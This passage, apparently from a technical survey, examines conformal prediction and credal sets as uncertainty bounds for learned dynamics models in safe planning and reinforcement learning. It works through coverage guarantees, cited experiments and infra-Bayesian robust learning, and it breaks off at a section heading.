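*Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) studies Cella and Martin's finer credal set, which uses all values of α together. Each candidate next state y has a plausibility, the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as its own. If some state has plausibility 1, the credal set contains every distribution under which the probability of any event is at most the highest plausibility in that event. States outside the conformal set have plausibility at most α, so every member of the credal set gives them a combined probability of at most α. Caprio and colleagues prove that the conformal set is exactly the region to which all members give probability at least 1 − α.

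That result connects the two kinds of set, but it does not show that the credal set contains the true next-state distribution. For that, the true probability of C has to be at least 1 − ε for the calibration data in hand and for the state-action pair in question, and marginal coverage ensures neither. (With training data labelled by whole distributions, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, get conformal sets whose members are distributions.)

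### Coverage given the calibration data

Once the calibration data are fixed, so is q, and the coverage is the probability that a new score is at most q. If the scores are independent and continuous, the coverage varies across calibration sets according to the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). This is because the probability that a new score is at most a given calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the kth smallest of n such probabilities. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the full proof.

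With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the distribution of coverage is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is just above 0.9, but about 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 0.9. With 95% confidence, coverage is at least 0.884, or at least 0.848 if there are only 100 calibration transitions. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail shows how often calibration sets give low coverage.

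An agent can therefore set ε to 0.116 instead of 0.1, or use a larger q. With 1,000 transitions, setting q to the 916th smallest score gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to decide how many calibration examples to collect before bounding the states a system can reach.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone does not guarantee good coverage given the calibration scores. Suppose the n + 1 scores are a known list of different numbers in random order. The marginal guarantee still holds, but the n calibration scores determine the remaining one, so the coverage given those scores is either 0 or 1.

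### Coverage for each input

Even with unlimited calibration data, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over inputs. If 90% of a robot's calibration transitions are on dry floor and 10% are on ice, 90% conformal sets can contain every next state on dry floor and miss every one on ice.

When there are only a few kinds of input, the remedy is to calibrate each kind separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − α for each kind. For α = 0.1, a kind with fewer than nine calibration transitions gets a set containing every possible next state. In a finite environment, the kinds could be state-action pairs, but the agent would again need to visit each pair repeatedly.

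If the inputs are continuous, so that no exact input has positive probability, no method can give useful coverage for every input without further assumptions. To prove this, take any input x and any outcome y, and suppose that one time in a billion the environment produces exactly x followed by y. A method that works for every environment must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 observations will almost never contain this rare exception, so the method must include y almost as often when the exception is absent. The exception can be made arbitrarily rare, so the method must include y at least 90% of the time in ordinary environments too.

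The same reasoning applies to every y, so if the outcomes are real numbers, the sets must have infinite expected length, even in smooth and simple environments. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the method could do as well by ignoring the data and returning every outcome 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. A guarantee for each state therefore needs an assumption, for example that the errors change only gradually from one state to the next.

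### An ensemble with the right ranking and the wrong scale

Many learned dynamics models estimate their own uncertainty, and the estimate varies with the input. One common estimate is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this estimate in the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. In one version, five predictors forecast the robot's next state, and a policy that trains in the simulator loses reward where the predictors disagree.

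At 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the average forecast, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. Even one step ahead, the figure was only 16%. If an agent used these one-standard-deviation bands as its set of possible next states, the set would look precise but would usually exclude the true next state.

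Part of the reason is that the five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The program also feeds the average forecast back to all five at every step, which stops their disagreement from growing as the errors do. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecasts, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. Five separately trained networks reached 60%, though on only four test trajectories.

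Multiplying the spread by a single constant can't correct it, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh also fitted a separate factor for each forecast length on nine episodes and tested the factors on the tenth. The share of errors inside the one-standard-deviation band was then within ten percentage points of the expected 68% at every length tested. However, the two-standard-deviation band at 100 steps contained only 84% of errors instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts.

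The results were less consistent for models that Singh trained and tested on new episodes. Average coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but the factors gave the right calibration in only 72 of 180 individual checks. The data came from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on a policy's performance is unknown.

Ensemble disagreement can still be useful as part of a conformal score. If the score is the prediction error divided by the disagreement, the ensemble determines where the sets are wider and the calibration data determine how wide they are overall.

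### Planning in a latent world model

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labour in a planner for robots that see only images. An encoder network compresses each 224 × 224 image into a short vector, with 5 or 12 numbers in the tasks with safety constraints. The "latent state" is this vector together with its change since the previous image, which serves as a velocity. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Including the change is meant to satisfy the Markov assumption. Replacing this latent state with a short history of encoded images reduced the success rate on one task from 83.5% to 1%.

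Let e be the difference between the actual and predicted next latent states. A covariance matrix Σ, estimated from half of the calibration data, describes which directions of error are common. In one task, Σ is the output of a network and depends on the state and action, while in the others it is constant. The score is eᵀΣ⁻¹e, which counts an error as large if it is large for its direction. The other half of the calibration data gives q, and the set of possible errors is the ellipsoid

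eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ q.

If Σ is a poor estimate, the ellipsoid has an inefficient shape, but q still gives it the right coverage.

The planner chooses a sequence of actions together with feedback rules that correct deviations from the planned path. It then computes a "tube" around the path that contains every latent state that errors within the ellipsoids could produce. Feedback keeps the tube narrow. For example, if each step adds an error of up to 1 and nothing corrects it, the deviation can reach 5 after five steps. If feedback halves the existing deviation at each step, the deviation stays below 2.

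The whole tube must also avoid latent states that a learned classifier labels unsafe, with a threshold calibrated on examples of unsafe states. It must stay inside an in-domain region, an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states, because few calibration states outside that region support the error bound.

### What the theorem guarantees

For a plan of T steps and a total failure probability δ, Nath and colleagues calibrate the ellipsoid at α = δ/T. They prove that the latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. Each error lies outside its ellipsoid with probability at most δ/T by the conformal argument, so the probability that this happens at any of the T steps is at most δ by the union bound.

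The theorem assumes that the score at each step of the robot's own run is exchangeable with the calibration scores. It also assumes that the ellipsoids used in planning contain those at the states the robot visits, which is automatically true if Σ is constant. The tubes must also be correct for a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the theorem adds no margin for the approximation error. The result applies to latent states, so mistakes by the safety classifier are a separate risk.

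The exchangeability assumption is the hardest to justify. The calibration data come from runs by expert controllers, but the planner chooses its own actions. Nath and colleagues describe the calibration transitions as held out, but also say that these transitions come from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the training and calibration sets overlap, the calibration errors will be too small. Successive transitions in a run are also correlated, so the tens of thousands used for calibration contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

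The experiments involved a two-joint arm that had to avoid certain angles (Reacher), a gripper that had to keep a cube below 9 cm (Cube), and two arms that had to move a rope over an obstacle (Rope). The researchers planned 35 test runs per task. The table gives the percentage of runs that were safe, then the percentage that were safe and reached the goal.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
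| Full method | 100, 100 | 94, 94 | 100, 89 |
| Same constraints and in-domain region, no tubes | 100, 97 | 31, 28 | 69, 61 |
| Learned safety filter | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 37, 37 |
| No safety constraints | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 54, 54 |

The second row shows that the tubes made a large difference for Cube and Rope but no difference to safety for Reacher. With 35 safe runs out of 35, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 8%.

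These results support the method more than the theorem. The calibration level α was 0.1 for Reacher and Cube and 0.4 for Rope, with plans of 5, 10 and 10 steps respectively. If α is the failure probability for a whole plan, the guarantees are 90%, 90% and 60%. If it applies to each step, the union bound guarantees 50% for Reacher and nothing for Cube or Rope. The planner also replans at every step, while the theorem covers one plan at a time. The rope experiments on real robot arms used only the planner without tubes.

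### From one step to a whole trajectory

The union bound gives a weaker guarantee for longer plans. With α = 0.01 per step, the failure probabilities over 50 steps add up to 0.5, so the guarantee for the whole plan is only 50%. The actual coverage would be 60.5% if the steps failed independently and 99% if they always failed together, but the conformal guarantee doesn't rule out the worst case, in which no two steps fail together.

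To guarantee 90% coverage over 50 steps this way, each step can fail with probability at most 0.002. The required rank k then exceeds n unless there are at least 499 calibration transitions. With exactly 499, q is the largest score. If q is the largest score, 95% confidence that per-step coverage is at least 99.8% requires 1,497 independent transitions.

The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score, such as its largest prediction error. One conformal bound then covers all the steps, and nine calibration trajectories are enough for a 90% guarantee. Nine trajectories of 50 steps contain 450 transitions, so this reduces the data needed only slightly. The larger benefit is that errors within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable.

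*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses one score per planning problem. A problem is a starting point, a goal, a time limit and a set of obstacles. Its score is the largest distance between the predicted and true positions, over all times and all plans that succeed in the model. After calibration, the planner enlarges every obstacle by q and shrinks the goal by q. Any plan that solves this tightened problem in the model then solves the original problem in reality with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds whichever such plan the planner chooses, because the score covers every plan that succeeds in the model.

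This probability is over random planning problems, so a robot could fail every time on one unusual arrangement of obstacles if such arrangements are rare. The probability also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan. If the planner finds plans for only half the problems, a 10% failure rate overall could be a 20% failure rate among the plans the robot carries out.

The researchers calibrated on 100 problems. They could not check every workable plan, so they approximated each score by the largest deviation among ten plans, which could make the scores too low for the theorem to hold. In tests on 100 new problems, coverage was still above the stated level throughout. For a simulated quadrotor, about 80% of executed plans succeeded at a stated level of 30%, and 100% succeeded at 90%. Planning without the margin succeeded about 55% of the time.

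The results were probably so much better than the stated levels because those levels were for the worst of ten plans, while each test involved only one plan, which is easier to cover. If deviations varied between plans but not between problems, a 30% level for the worst of ten would be an 89% level for a single plan.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

A robot that keeps learning has no fixed model and no fixed distribution of transitions. Adaptive conformal prediction gives up the probability guarantee and instead adjusts the level after each step:

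α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − miss_t).

Here α is the target error rate, η is a step size, and miss_t is 1 if the set missed the next state and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it slightly and makes the next set smaller.

Adding up the updates over K steps gives

number of misses = αK + (α₁ − α_(K+1))/η.

If α_t falls below zero, the program allows every outcome, so it cannot miss again until α_t returns to zero or above. α_t therefore always stays above −η, and the number of misses in K steps is less than αK + α₁/η + 1 for any data. With α = α₁ = 0.02 and η = 0.01, there can be at most 22 misses in 1,000 steps.

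However, the misses can occur when errors are most dangerous. A robot whose prediction sets contain the true outcome on open ground but miss it at every cliff edge could still meet the coverage target. The method can also meet the target with useless sets that alternate between containing every outcome and containing none. When the set contains every outcome, a robust planner may find no action it can certify as safe.

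*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this update to set a safety margin while a robot learns its dynamics. Its theorem treats 1 − α as the probability of safety at each step, but the update rule does not guarantee this probability. In simulations with α = 0.02, a cart balancing a pole stayed safe throughout training in all 100 runs, and a quadrotor did so in 98. Without the margin, the numbers were 19 and 0. The quadrotor result does not confirm the theorem, even though 98% equals 1 − α, because the 98% is for entire training runs and α is an error rate per step.

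### A new policy breaks exchangeability

Planning changes the distribution of transitions. Suppose a model is accurate to 1 cm for 95% of the transitions in the calibration data. In the other 5%, it predicts a shortcut through a wall, and its error is 50 cm. A 90% conformal set has a radius of 1 cm. A planner seeking the fastest route will take the shortcut every time, and the set there will never contain the true next state.

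*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) distinguishes between describing a fixed policy and choosing one. Existing methods can correct conformal sets for a new policy if it is fixed in advance. Using those sets to select the policy makes the policy itself depend on the calibration data, which invalidates the guarantee. Keeping the robot inside an in-domain region limits how unfamiliar its states can be, but doesn't make its transitions exchangeable with the old ones.

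The correction for a fixed policy weights each calibration score by the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. For example, suppose the old policy drove fast 10% of the time and the new one will do so 50% of the time. Each fast transition then has a weight of 5 and each slow one a weight of 0.56. The agent uses a weighted quantile of the scores, with some weight reserved for the unknown new score. If 100 of 1,000 calibration transitions were fast, the weighted set of 1,000 provides about as much information as 360 equally weighted transitions.

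This correction works for a single decision from the same distribution of states. Over a trajectory, the policy also changes which states the robot reaches, so the weights multiply. Ten fast actions in a row would have a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, and a few trajectories would dominate the result. The correction is impossible if the old policy never took an action that the new one takes.

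Prinster and colleagues trace these weights from a 2019 method for a known change in inputs, through a 2022 method for one round in which the data influence the next inputs, to a 2024 method for many rounds. Their own method also covers the choice of policy. It starts with a safe policy, whose risk is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy, whose risk is unknown. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy drives fast 10% of the time, the optimised policy does so 80% of the time, and β = 2. Fast and slow driving then each get 0.2 before rescaling, so the resulting policy drives fast half the time.

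The method increases β from a very cautious value and stops before the weighted estimate of risk, including an allowance for the unknown next loss, exceeds α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one observation were replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The theorem requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. It also requires the distribution of situations the agent faces to stay the same.

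In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences for a synthetic version of a protein design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon breaking the constraints. The method kept the violation rate close to the chosen limit, and moderately loose limits gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The method bounds the average loss from an action, but it does not provide a set of next states or transition models for planning further ahead.

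Another option is to fix the robot's policy first and then collect new calibration trajectories with it. The conformal guarantee then applies to that policy, provided that the new trajectories and later ones are exchangeable. But if the policy uses q, as the planner in Nath and colleagues' system does, updating q changes the policy and the calibration has to start again. Collecting the new trajectories also means running the policy before it has any safety guarantee.

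## Conformal sets of distributions

Conformal prediction works for targets of any kind, so the target can be a probability distribution. The resulting set contains distributions, so an agent can use it as a credal set without first having to convert a set of next states into one. Javanmardi and colleagues developed this method in 2024 for classification problems where people disagree about the right label. The target for each input is the distribution of labels that people would give.

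### Calibrating on distributions

A model predicts a distribution g for each input, and each calibration input comes with its true distribution λ. A score measures how much g and λ disagree. The threshold q comes from the sorted calibration scores, as in split conformal prediction, and the set for a new input contains every distribution whose score is at most q. If the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, the set contains the new input's true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. The model can train on ordinary labels, so only the calibration data need distributions as targets.

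The total variation score is half the L1 distance, so if q = 0.1 and the model predicts (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) for the shared example, the set is an L1 ball of radius 0.2 in which the third state's probability is at least 0.4. The agent does not need data on that state-action pair to construct this set.

Javanmardi and colleagues compared five scores on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers used 500 of the 3,113 pairs for calibration and another 500 for testing. Over ten random splits, average coverage matched or exceeded the stated levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table shows how much of the space of distributions the 80% sets filled for three of the pairs.

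| Score | Definition | Share of all distributions in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the L1 distance between λ and g | 24%, 33%, 31% |
| Wasserstein | least cost of moving probability to turn g into λ | 28%, 33%, 26% |
| Kullback-Leibler | Σ λ(k) log(λ(k)/g(k)) | 18%, 20%, 27% |
| Inner product | 1 − Σ λ(k) g(k) | 36%, 41%, 34% |
| Relative likelihood | 1 − density at λ / highest density | 6%, 47%, 8% |

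For the last score, the model predicts a Dirichlet distribution over possible values of λ instead of a single distribution, so the set can be smaller where the model is more confident. The total variation score uses the same radius for every input. To make such sets more adaptive, Javanmardi and colleagues suggest dividing the score by the entropy of the prediction plus a constant, since errors on ChaosNLI varied more when the prediction was spread out.

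The inner product score is a poor choice for planning. In the shared example, the prediction (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) has a score of 0.62 against itself, while a distribution that puts all its probability on the third state has a score of 0.5. The set therefore excludes the model's own prediction if q is below 0.62, and if q is below 0.5, the set is empty and has no robust value.

These sets are also large for planning. A total variation ball that fills 33% of the three-outcome space must have a radius of at least 0.23. With a discount factor of 0.99, an opponent that could move 0.23 of the probability at every step to a state with no reward and no exit would reduce a value of 100 to about 4. The radius measures the model's errors, so a more accurate dynamics model would shrink the ball, but more calibration data would not shrink it much.

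### Targets known only from a few labels

One hundred answers per sentence pair give only an estimate of λ, as do the roughly 51 answers per photograph in a second data set, CIFAR-10H. The conformal guarantee therefore covers the observed frequencies, not the true distribution.

To measure the effect, Javanmardi and colleagues created artificial problems with known distributions and drew 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels per input. In almost every setting, even with one label, the sets contained the true distribution at about the stated rate or more often, but they were generally larger when there were fewer labels. In one example, the 95% total variation set contained every distribution with one label per input, but only 6% of them with 100 labels.

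The shared example shows why single observed states are uninformative as labels. The total variation distance between an observed state and the prediction is 1 minus that state's predicted probability, so the three states have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. With α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, q is 0.8, and every distribution over the three states lies within 0.8 of the prediction.

Single labels can also produce sets that are too small. Suppose every action fails 5% of the time but the model predicts certain success. With one observed outcome per calibration pair, about 95% of the scores are 0, so a 90% threshold is also 0. The set then contains only the model's wrong prediction and never covers the true distribution.

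Javanmardi and colleagues prove a guarantee for noisy targets by assuming that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the scores computed from the true and observed distributions differ by less than ε. They calibrate at the error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and add ε to q. Their proof uses δ to bound the chance of a difference of at least ε among the cases where the observed distribution is covered, but the assumption bounds that chance only over all cases. A union bound avoids this problem and gives the slightly stricter rate α − δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rate falls from 0.053 to 0.05.

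Javanmardi and colleagues don't say how to choose ε and δ in general. For total variation scores, ordinary sampling bounds provide them, because the error in a score is at most the total variation distance between the observed and true distributions. ε can be half the radius of a Weissman ball. *Data-driven distributionally robust control of partially observable jump linear systems* (2021) also uses this ball for estimated transition probabilities. With three outcomes, 100 labels per input and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.16. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires about 25,000 labels per input.

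### What this would take for an environment

For dynamics, the inputs would be state-action pairs and the targets would be their next-state distributions. No published work appears to have calibrated credal sets on the true next-state distributions of a decision process. The requirements below follow from the theorems, but no experiment has tested them.

Someone would have to return the environment to exactly the same state many times and repeat the same action, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot. With 100 calibration pairs and ε = 0.01, this takes about 2.5 million transitions if there are three next states and about 36 million if there are 100. These data would support sets for any number of new pairs, including pairs the agent has never visited. But the new pairs would have to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, which fails if a planner chooses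 which pairs to visit.

A simulator may provide the exact probabilities, but the sets then cover the simulator's distributions. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) takes a similar approach in classification, using a large model to supply the calibration targets for a small one. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, says that the resulting sets contain the large model's distributions with high probability. If the large model is wrong, the set can exclude the truth. If a simulator is known to be within ε of the real environment in total variation at every pair, adding ε to q would make the guarantee hold for the real environment.

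Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, come closest to the proposed transfer. They put a Kullback-Leibler ball around a learned model's prediction of the next latent state, exclude unfamiliar latent states, and calibrate the set with conformal prediction. On a robot arm, a safety filter that plans for the worst case in this set reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. But the model is trained to match the encoder's distribution given the next image. In one of their examples, a car randomly reverses its steering commands. The next image shows which way the car turned, so the encoder's distribution should concentrate on that outcome, while the true next-state distribution includes both.

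A credal set can also cover the true distribution without resets. *Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) considers single decisions in which each input has its own unknown outcome distribution and the data contain one outcome from each. An ordinary conformal set C misses the next outcome with probability at most β, so the true distribution's probability outside C is at most β on average. By Markov's inequality, this probability exceeds β/α with probability at most α. The credal set of all distributions that give C a probability of at least 1 − β/α therefore contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

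This provides the guarantee that was missing from the simple conversion of a set of next states to a credal set, but it still holds only on average over inputs and calibration data. To limit the probability outside C to 0.01 with α = 0.1, β must be 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration transitions. In the example where actions fail 5% of the time, setting β to 0.01 makes C include both outcomes, so the credal set is safe but allows any failure rate. Zhang and Zhu get finer sets by combining several values of β.

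### Coverage on a share of the pairs

Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, call credal sets partially valid if they contain the true distribution for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. For each input, they compute the smallest set of labels that has probability at least 1 − α under every distribution in the credal set. If the credal sets are partially valid, the label set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. There is no guarantee for the remaining inputs, so with α = ε = 0.1, the guaranteed average coverage is only 81%.

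They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has ten labels, using total variation balls and a target label coverage of 90%.

| ε | Images whose credal set contained the true distribution | Images with at least 90% label coverage | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 6.55 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 93% | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 84% | 1.18 |

More images reached the target than had valid credal sets because containment is sufficient but not necessary for coverage. The same is true for a robust value. The label sets grow sharply at ε = 0.1, probably because the ball's radius passes 0.1 there. Beyond that radius, the most likely label alone cannot guarantee 90% coverage, and the missing probability could belong to any of the other nine labels.

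Partial validity guarantees much less for a robust value than for a single label, because the containment argument requires a valid set at every state-action pair the policy can reach. If 20 independent sets are each valid with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them are valid is only about 12%.

If even one state's set excludes the true distribution, the robust value can be far above the true value. Suppose a policy cycles through 20 states, earning 1 per step, and the model predicts that it never falls into a trap with no reward. With total variation balls of radius 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robust value is 91. If the agent actually falls into the trap half the time at one state and never at the other 19, the true value just after it passes that state is 31.

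With δ = 0.1, a union bound over 100 pairs requires at least 999 calibration pairs with well-estimated distributions. To cover a known list of 100 pairs, it would be easier to estimate their distributions directly.

Calibrating on whole environments would avoid this problem. An engineer with many random mazes in a simulator could give each maze one score, the model's largest error over all its state-action pairs. If a new maze is exchangeable with nine calibration mazes, then with probability at least 90% all its sets are valid simultaneously, so the robust values hold for every policy in that maze. The drawback is that the radius must be as large as the worst error at any pair in the nine mazes.

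Partial validity can still limit the error in a robust value if the share ε refers to the policy's own visits, with later visits discounted. At a pair with an invalid set, the robust Bellman equation can overstate the value by at most γD, where D is the range of the robust value function. Summed over all visits, the overstatement is at most

εγD / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is 990 if values range from 0 to 100, which is useless. If the robust values of any two states differ by at most 1, it is 9.9. Even then, the calibration pairs would have to reflect the policy's visits, and conformal prediction would control ε only on average over calibration sets.

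### The credal set implied by ordinary conformal scores

The credal set from the previous section, defined by conformal plausibilities, does not require distributions as targets. Caprio and colleagues show that its "imprecise highest density region", the smallest region to which every distribution in the set gives probability at least 1 − α, is the ordinary conformal set.

This requires the assumption, called consonance, that at least one outcome has plausibility 1. Otherwise, the total probability of all outcomes could not exceed the highest plausibility, which would be below 1, and no distribution could satisfy that limit. With continuous outcomes the assumption usually holds, because the outcome that best fits the data has plausibility 1. If it fails, one can raise the highest plausibility to 1. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz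 and colleagues, 2024) constructs credal sets directly for ambiguous labels, a case where the assumption is unnecessary.

If the score in the shared example is 1 minus a state's observed frequency, the three plausibilities after ten transitions are 6/11, 3/11 and 1, so the third state's probability lies between 5/11 and 1. After 1,000 transitions, it lies between 0.4995 and 1. The upper limit stays at 1 however much data the agent collects, so the set always includes the distribution that gives the third state probability 1. Caprio and colleagues note the same distortion towards the edge of the space in a similar example.

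The lower limit has the opposite problem. If the third state is the most common, with k occurrences in n transitions, the limit is k/(n + 1), the same as in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1. This exceeds the true probability of 0.5 in 38% of data sets with ten transitions and 49% of those with 1,000. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the credal set contains the true distribution, but marginal coverage does not guarantee this for a particular data set.

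The credal set also adds no information about a particular state-action pair. With a learned model, the scores come from many pairs, and a next state's plausibility depends only on how its score ranks among those scores. Two pairs with the same predictions therefore get the same credal set, even if their true distributions are completely different. Calibrating each pair separately would distinguish them, but an agent that has visited each pair often enough to do that could compute an ordinary confidence region instead.

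## Environments with no single transition model

Confidence and credible regions for transition models assume that every visit to a state-action pair draws the next state from the same distribution. Suppose instead that an unobserved factor sets a coin's chance of heads before each toss, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. If that chance stays near 0.6 for 1,000 tosses, the 95% Hoeffding interval for it is about 0.56 to 0.64. This interval excludes 0.3, which may be the chance of heads on the next toss. After 100,000 such tosses, the interval narrows to about 0.596 to 0.604 and still excludes 0.3.

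Hoeffding's inequality still applies when the biases vary, so the interval covers the average of the biases used so far with at least 95% probability. But that average may differ from the bias of the next toss, and it may never converge. If the bias is 0.6 for 1,000 tosses, 0.3 for the next 2,000, 0.6 for the next 4,000 and so on, the frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.5. The interval shrinks around this moving frequency and soon excludes both biases. A Bayesian posterior for a single unknown bias also narrows around the moving frequency and soon puts almost no probability near either bias.

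In principle, the agent could restore a fixed transition model by including the hidden mechanism in the state, but Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an exact Markov description of the physical world would need an astronomically large state space. Other agents create a further obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an example in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may lie outside it, and if Bob adopts such a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a natural class that contains its own good learners is called the grain of truth problem and is still open in general.

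### Hypotheses that are themselves sets

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that does not assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's models. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its originators, describes it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as bringing imprecise probability into reinforcement learning to avoid this assumption. A hypothesis can then limit what may happen without describing the environment completely.

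In Appel and Kosoy's version, a hypothesis M assigns each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. An environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history, the distribution for each action a lies in M(a). Within those limits, the distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything the agent has done. Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if a coin's bias always stays between 0.3 and 0.6, the hypothesis that it stays between 0.2 and 0.7 is also true.

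Let v(a) be the lowest expected reward that M(a) allows for action a, and let V be the highest v(a) over all actions. The regret against M over T rounds is

T × V − expected total reward,

in the consistent environment that makes this difference largest.

Suppose in each round the agent can bet on heads, for a reward of 1 if it wins, or take a sure 0.45. Under the hypothesis "0.3 to 0.6", the bet guarantees only 0.3 on average, so V is 0.45. An agent with low regret against this hypothesis must average nearly 0.45 however the bias moves within the range. If the agent also considers the hypothesis "exactly 0.6" and the coin stays at 0.6, low regret against both hypotheses requires it to average nearly 0.6.

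This arrangement separates two kinds of uncertainty. The credal set describes what can vary from one round to the next, and more data do not shrink it. Uncertainty about which credal set is right is ordinary statistical uncertainty, which more data reduce.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, and the split between beach and cinema varies unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. Each hypothesis specifies an average number of trips, and its credal set allows every split. The city can learn the average from traffic counts, but it always has to plan for the worst split. If there are 1,000 trips a day and the average wait is 15 seconds on the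 way to the beach and 5 on the way to the cinema, the city must plan for 15,000 seconds of waiting, even if half the residents usually go to the cinema.

V is a modest benchmark for regret, since many studies of adversarial learning compare the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because an earlier result showed that, in some robust decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

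### Learning a hypothesis by betting

The betting argument behind confidence sequences tests one probability or one distribution at a time. Appel and Kosoy extend it to credal sets with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and in each round the algorithm announces odds, which are a predicted distribution m over observations for each action. If m lies in M(a), the bettor for M does not bet. Otherwise the algorithm finds the distribution q in M(a) that is closest to m in Hellinger distance, whose square is

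D² = 1 − Σ √( m(o) q(o) ), summing over observations o.

When o occurs, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by √(q(o)/m(o)) + D².

For example, suppose the odds give heads a probability of 0.7 and the hypothesis is that the coin's bias is between 0.3 and 0.6. The closest allowed bias is 0.6, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.931 after heads and 1.160 after tails. If the probability of heads is in fact 0.7, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If the hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at least 1.023.

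The bettor for a true hypothesis therefore profits on average whenever the odds leave its set. But the algorithm chooses odds that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens, so no bettor can profit for long. The odds must end up in or near the sets of the true hypotheses. The bettor for a false hypothesis loses its wealth. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the odds reflect this, the bettor for "0.3 to 0.6" typically has about 0.5% of its wealth left after 1,000 tosses.

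For a finite list of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy prove a limit on the error. Take any true hypothesis and add up the squared distances from the odds to its set over all rounds, averaging in each round over the agent's random choice of action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most

β = ln( 2 × number of hypotheses / δ ).

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this is 10.6, regardless of the run's length. If the agent discards each hypothesis once its total passes β, a given true hypothesis survives the whole run with probability at least 95%. This is a form of coverage, but the target is a hypothesis about the limits within which the environment's behavior can vary. For an infinite class, the algorithm uses a finite selection of hypotheses and enlarges their sets slightly, so that each original hypothesis lies inside one of them.

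Odds can lie inside the right set and still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an action's average reward is at least 0.7. If the actual average is 0.8 and the odds predict 0.9, the odds are consistent with the hypothesis but overestimate the reward in every round. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the odds overestimate the reward, which limits the sum of the overestimates to the order of √T.

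### The regret bound and its conditions

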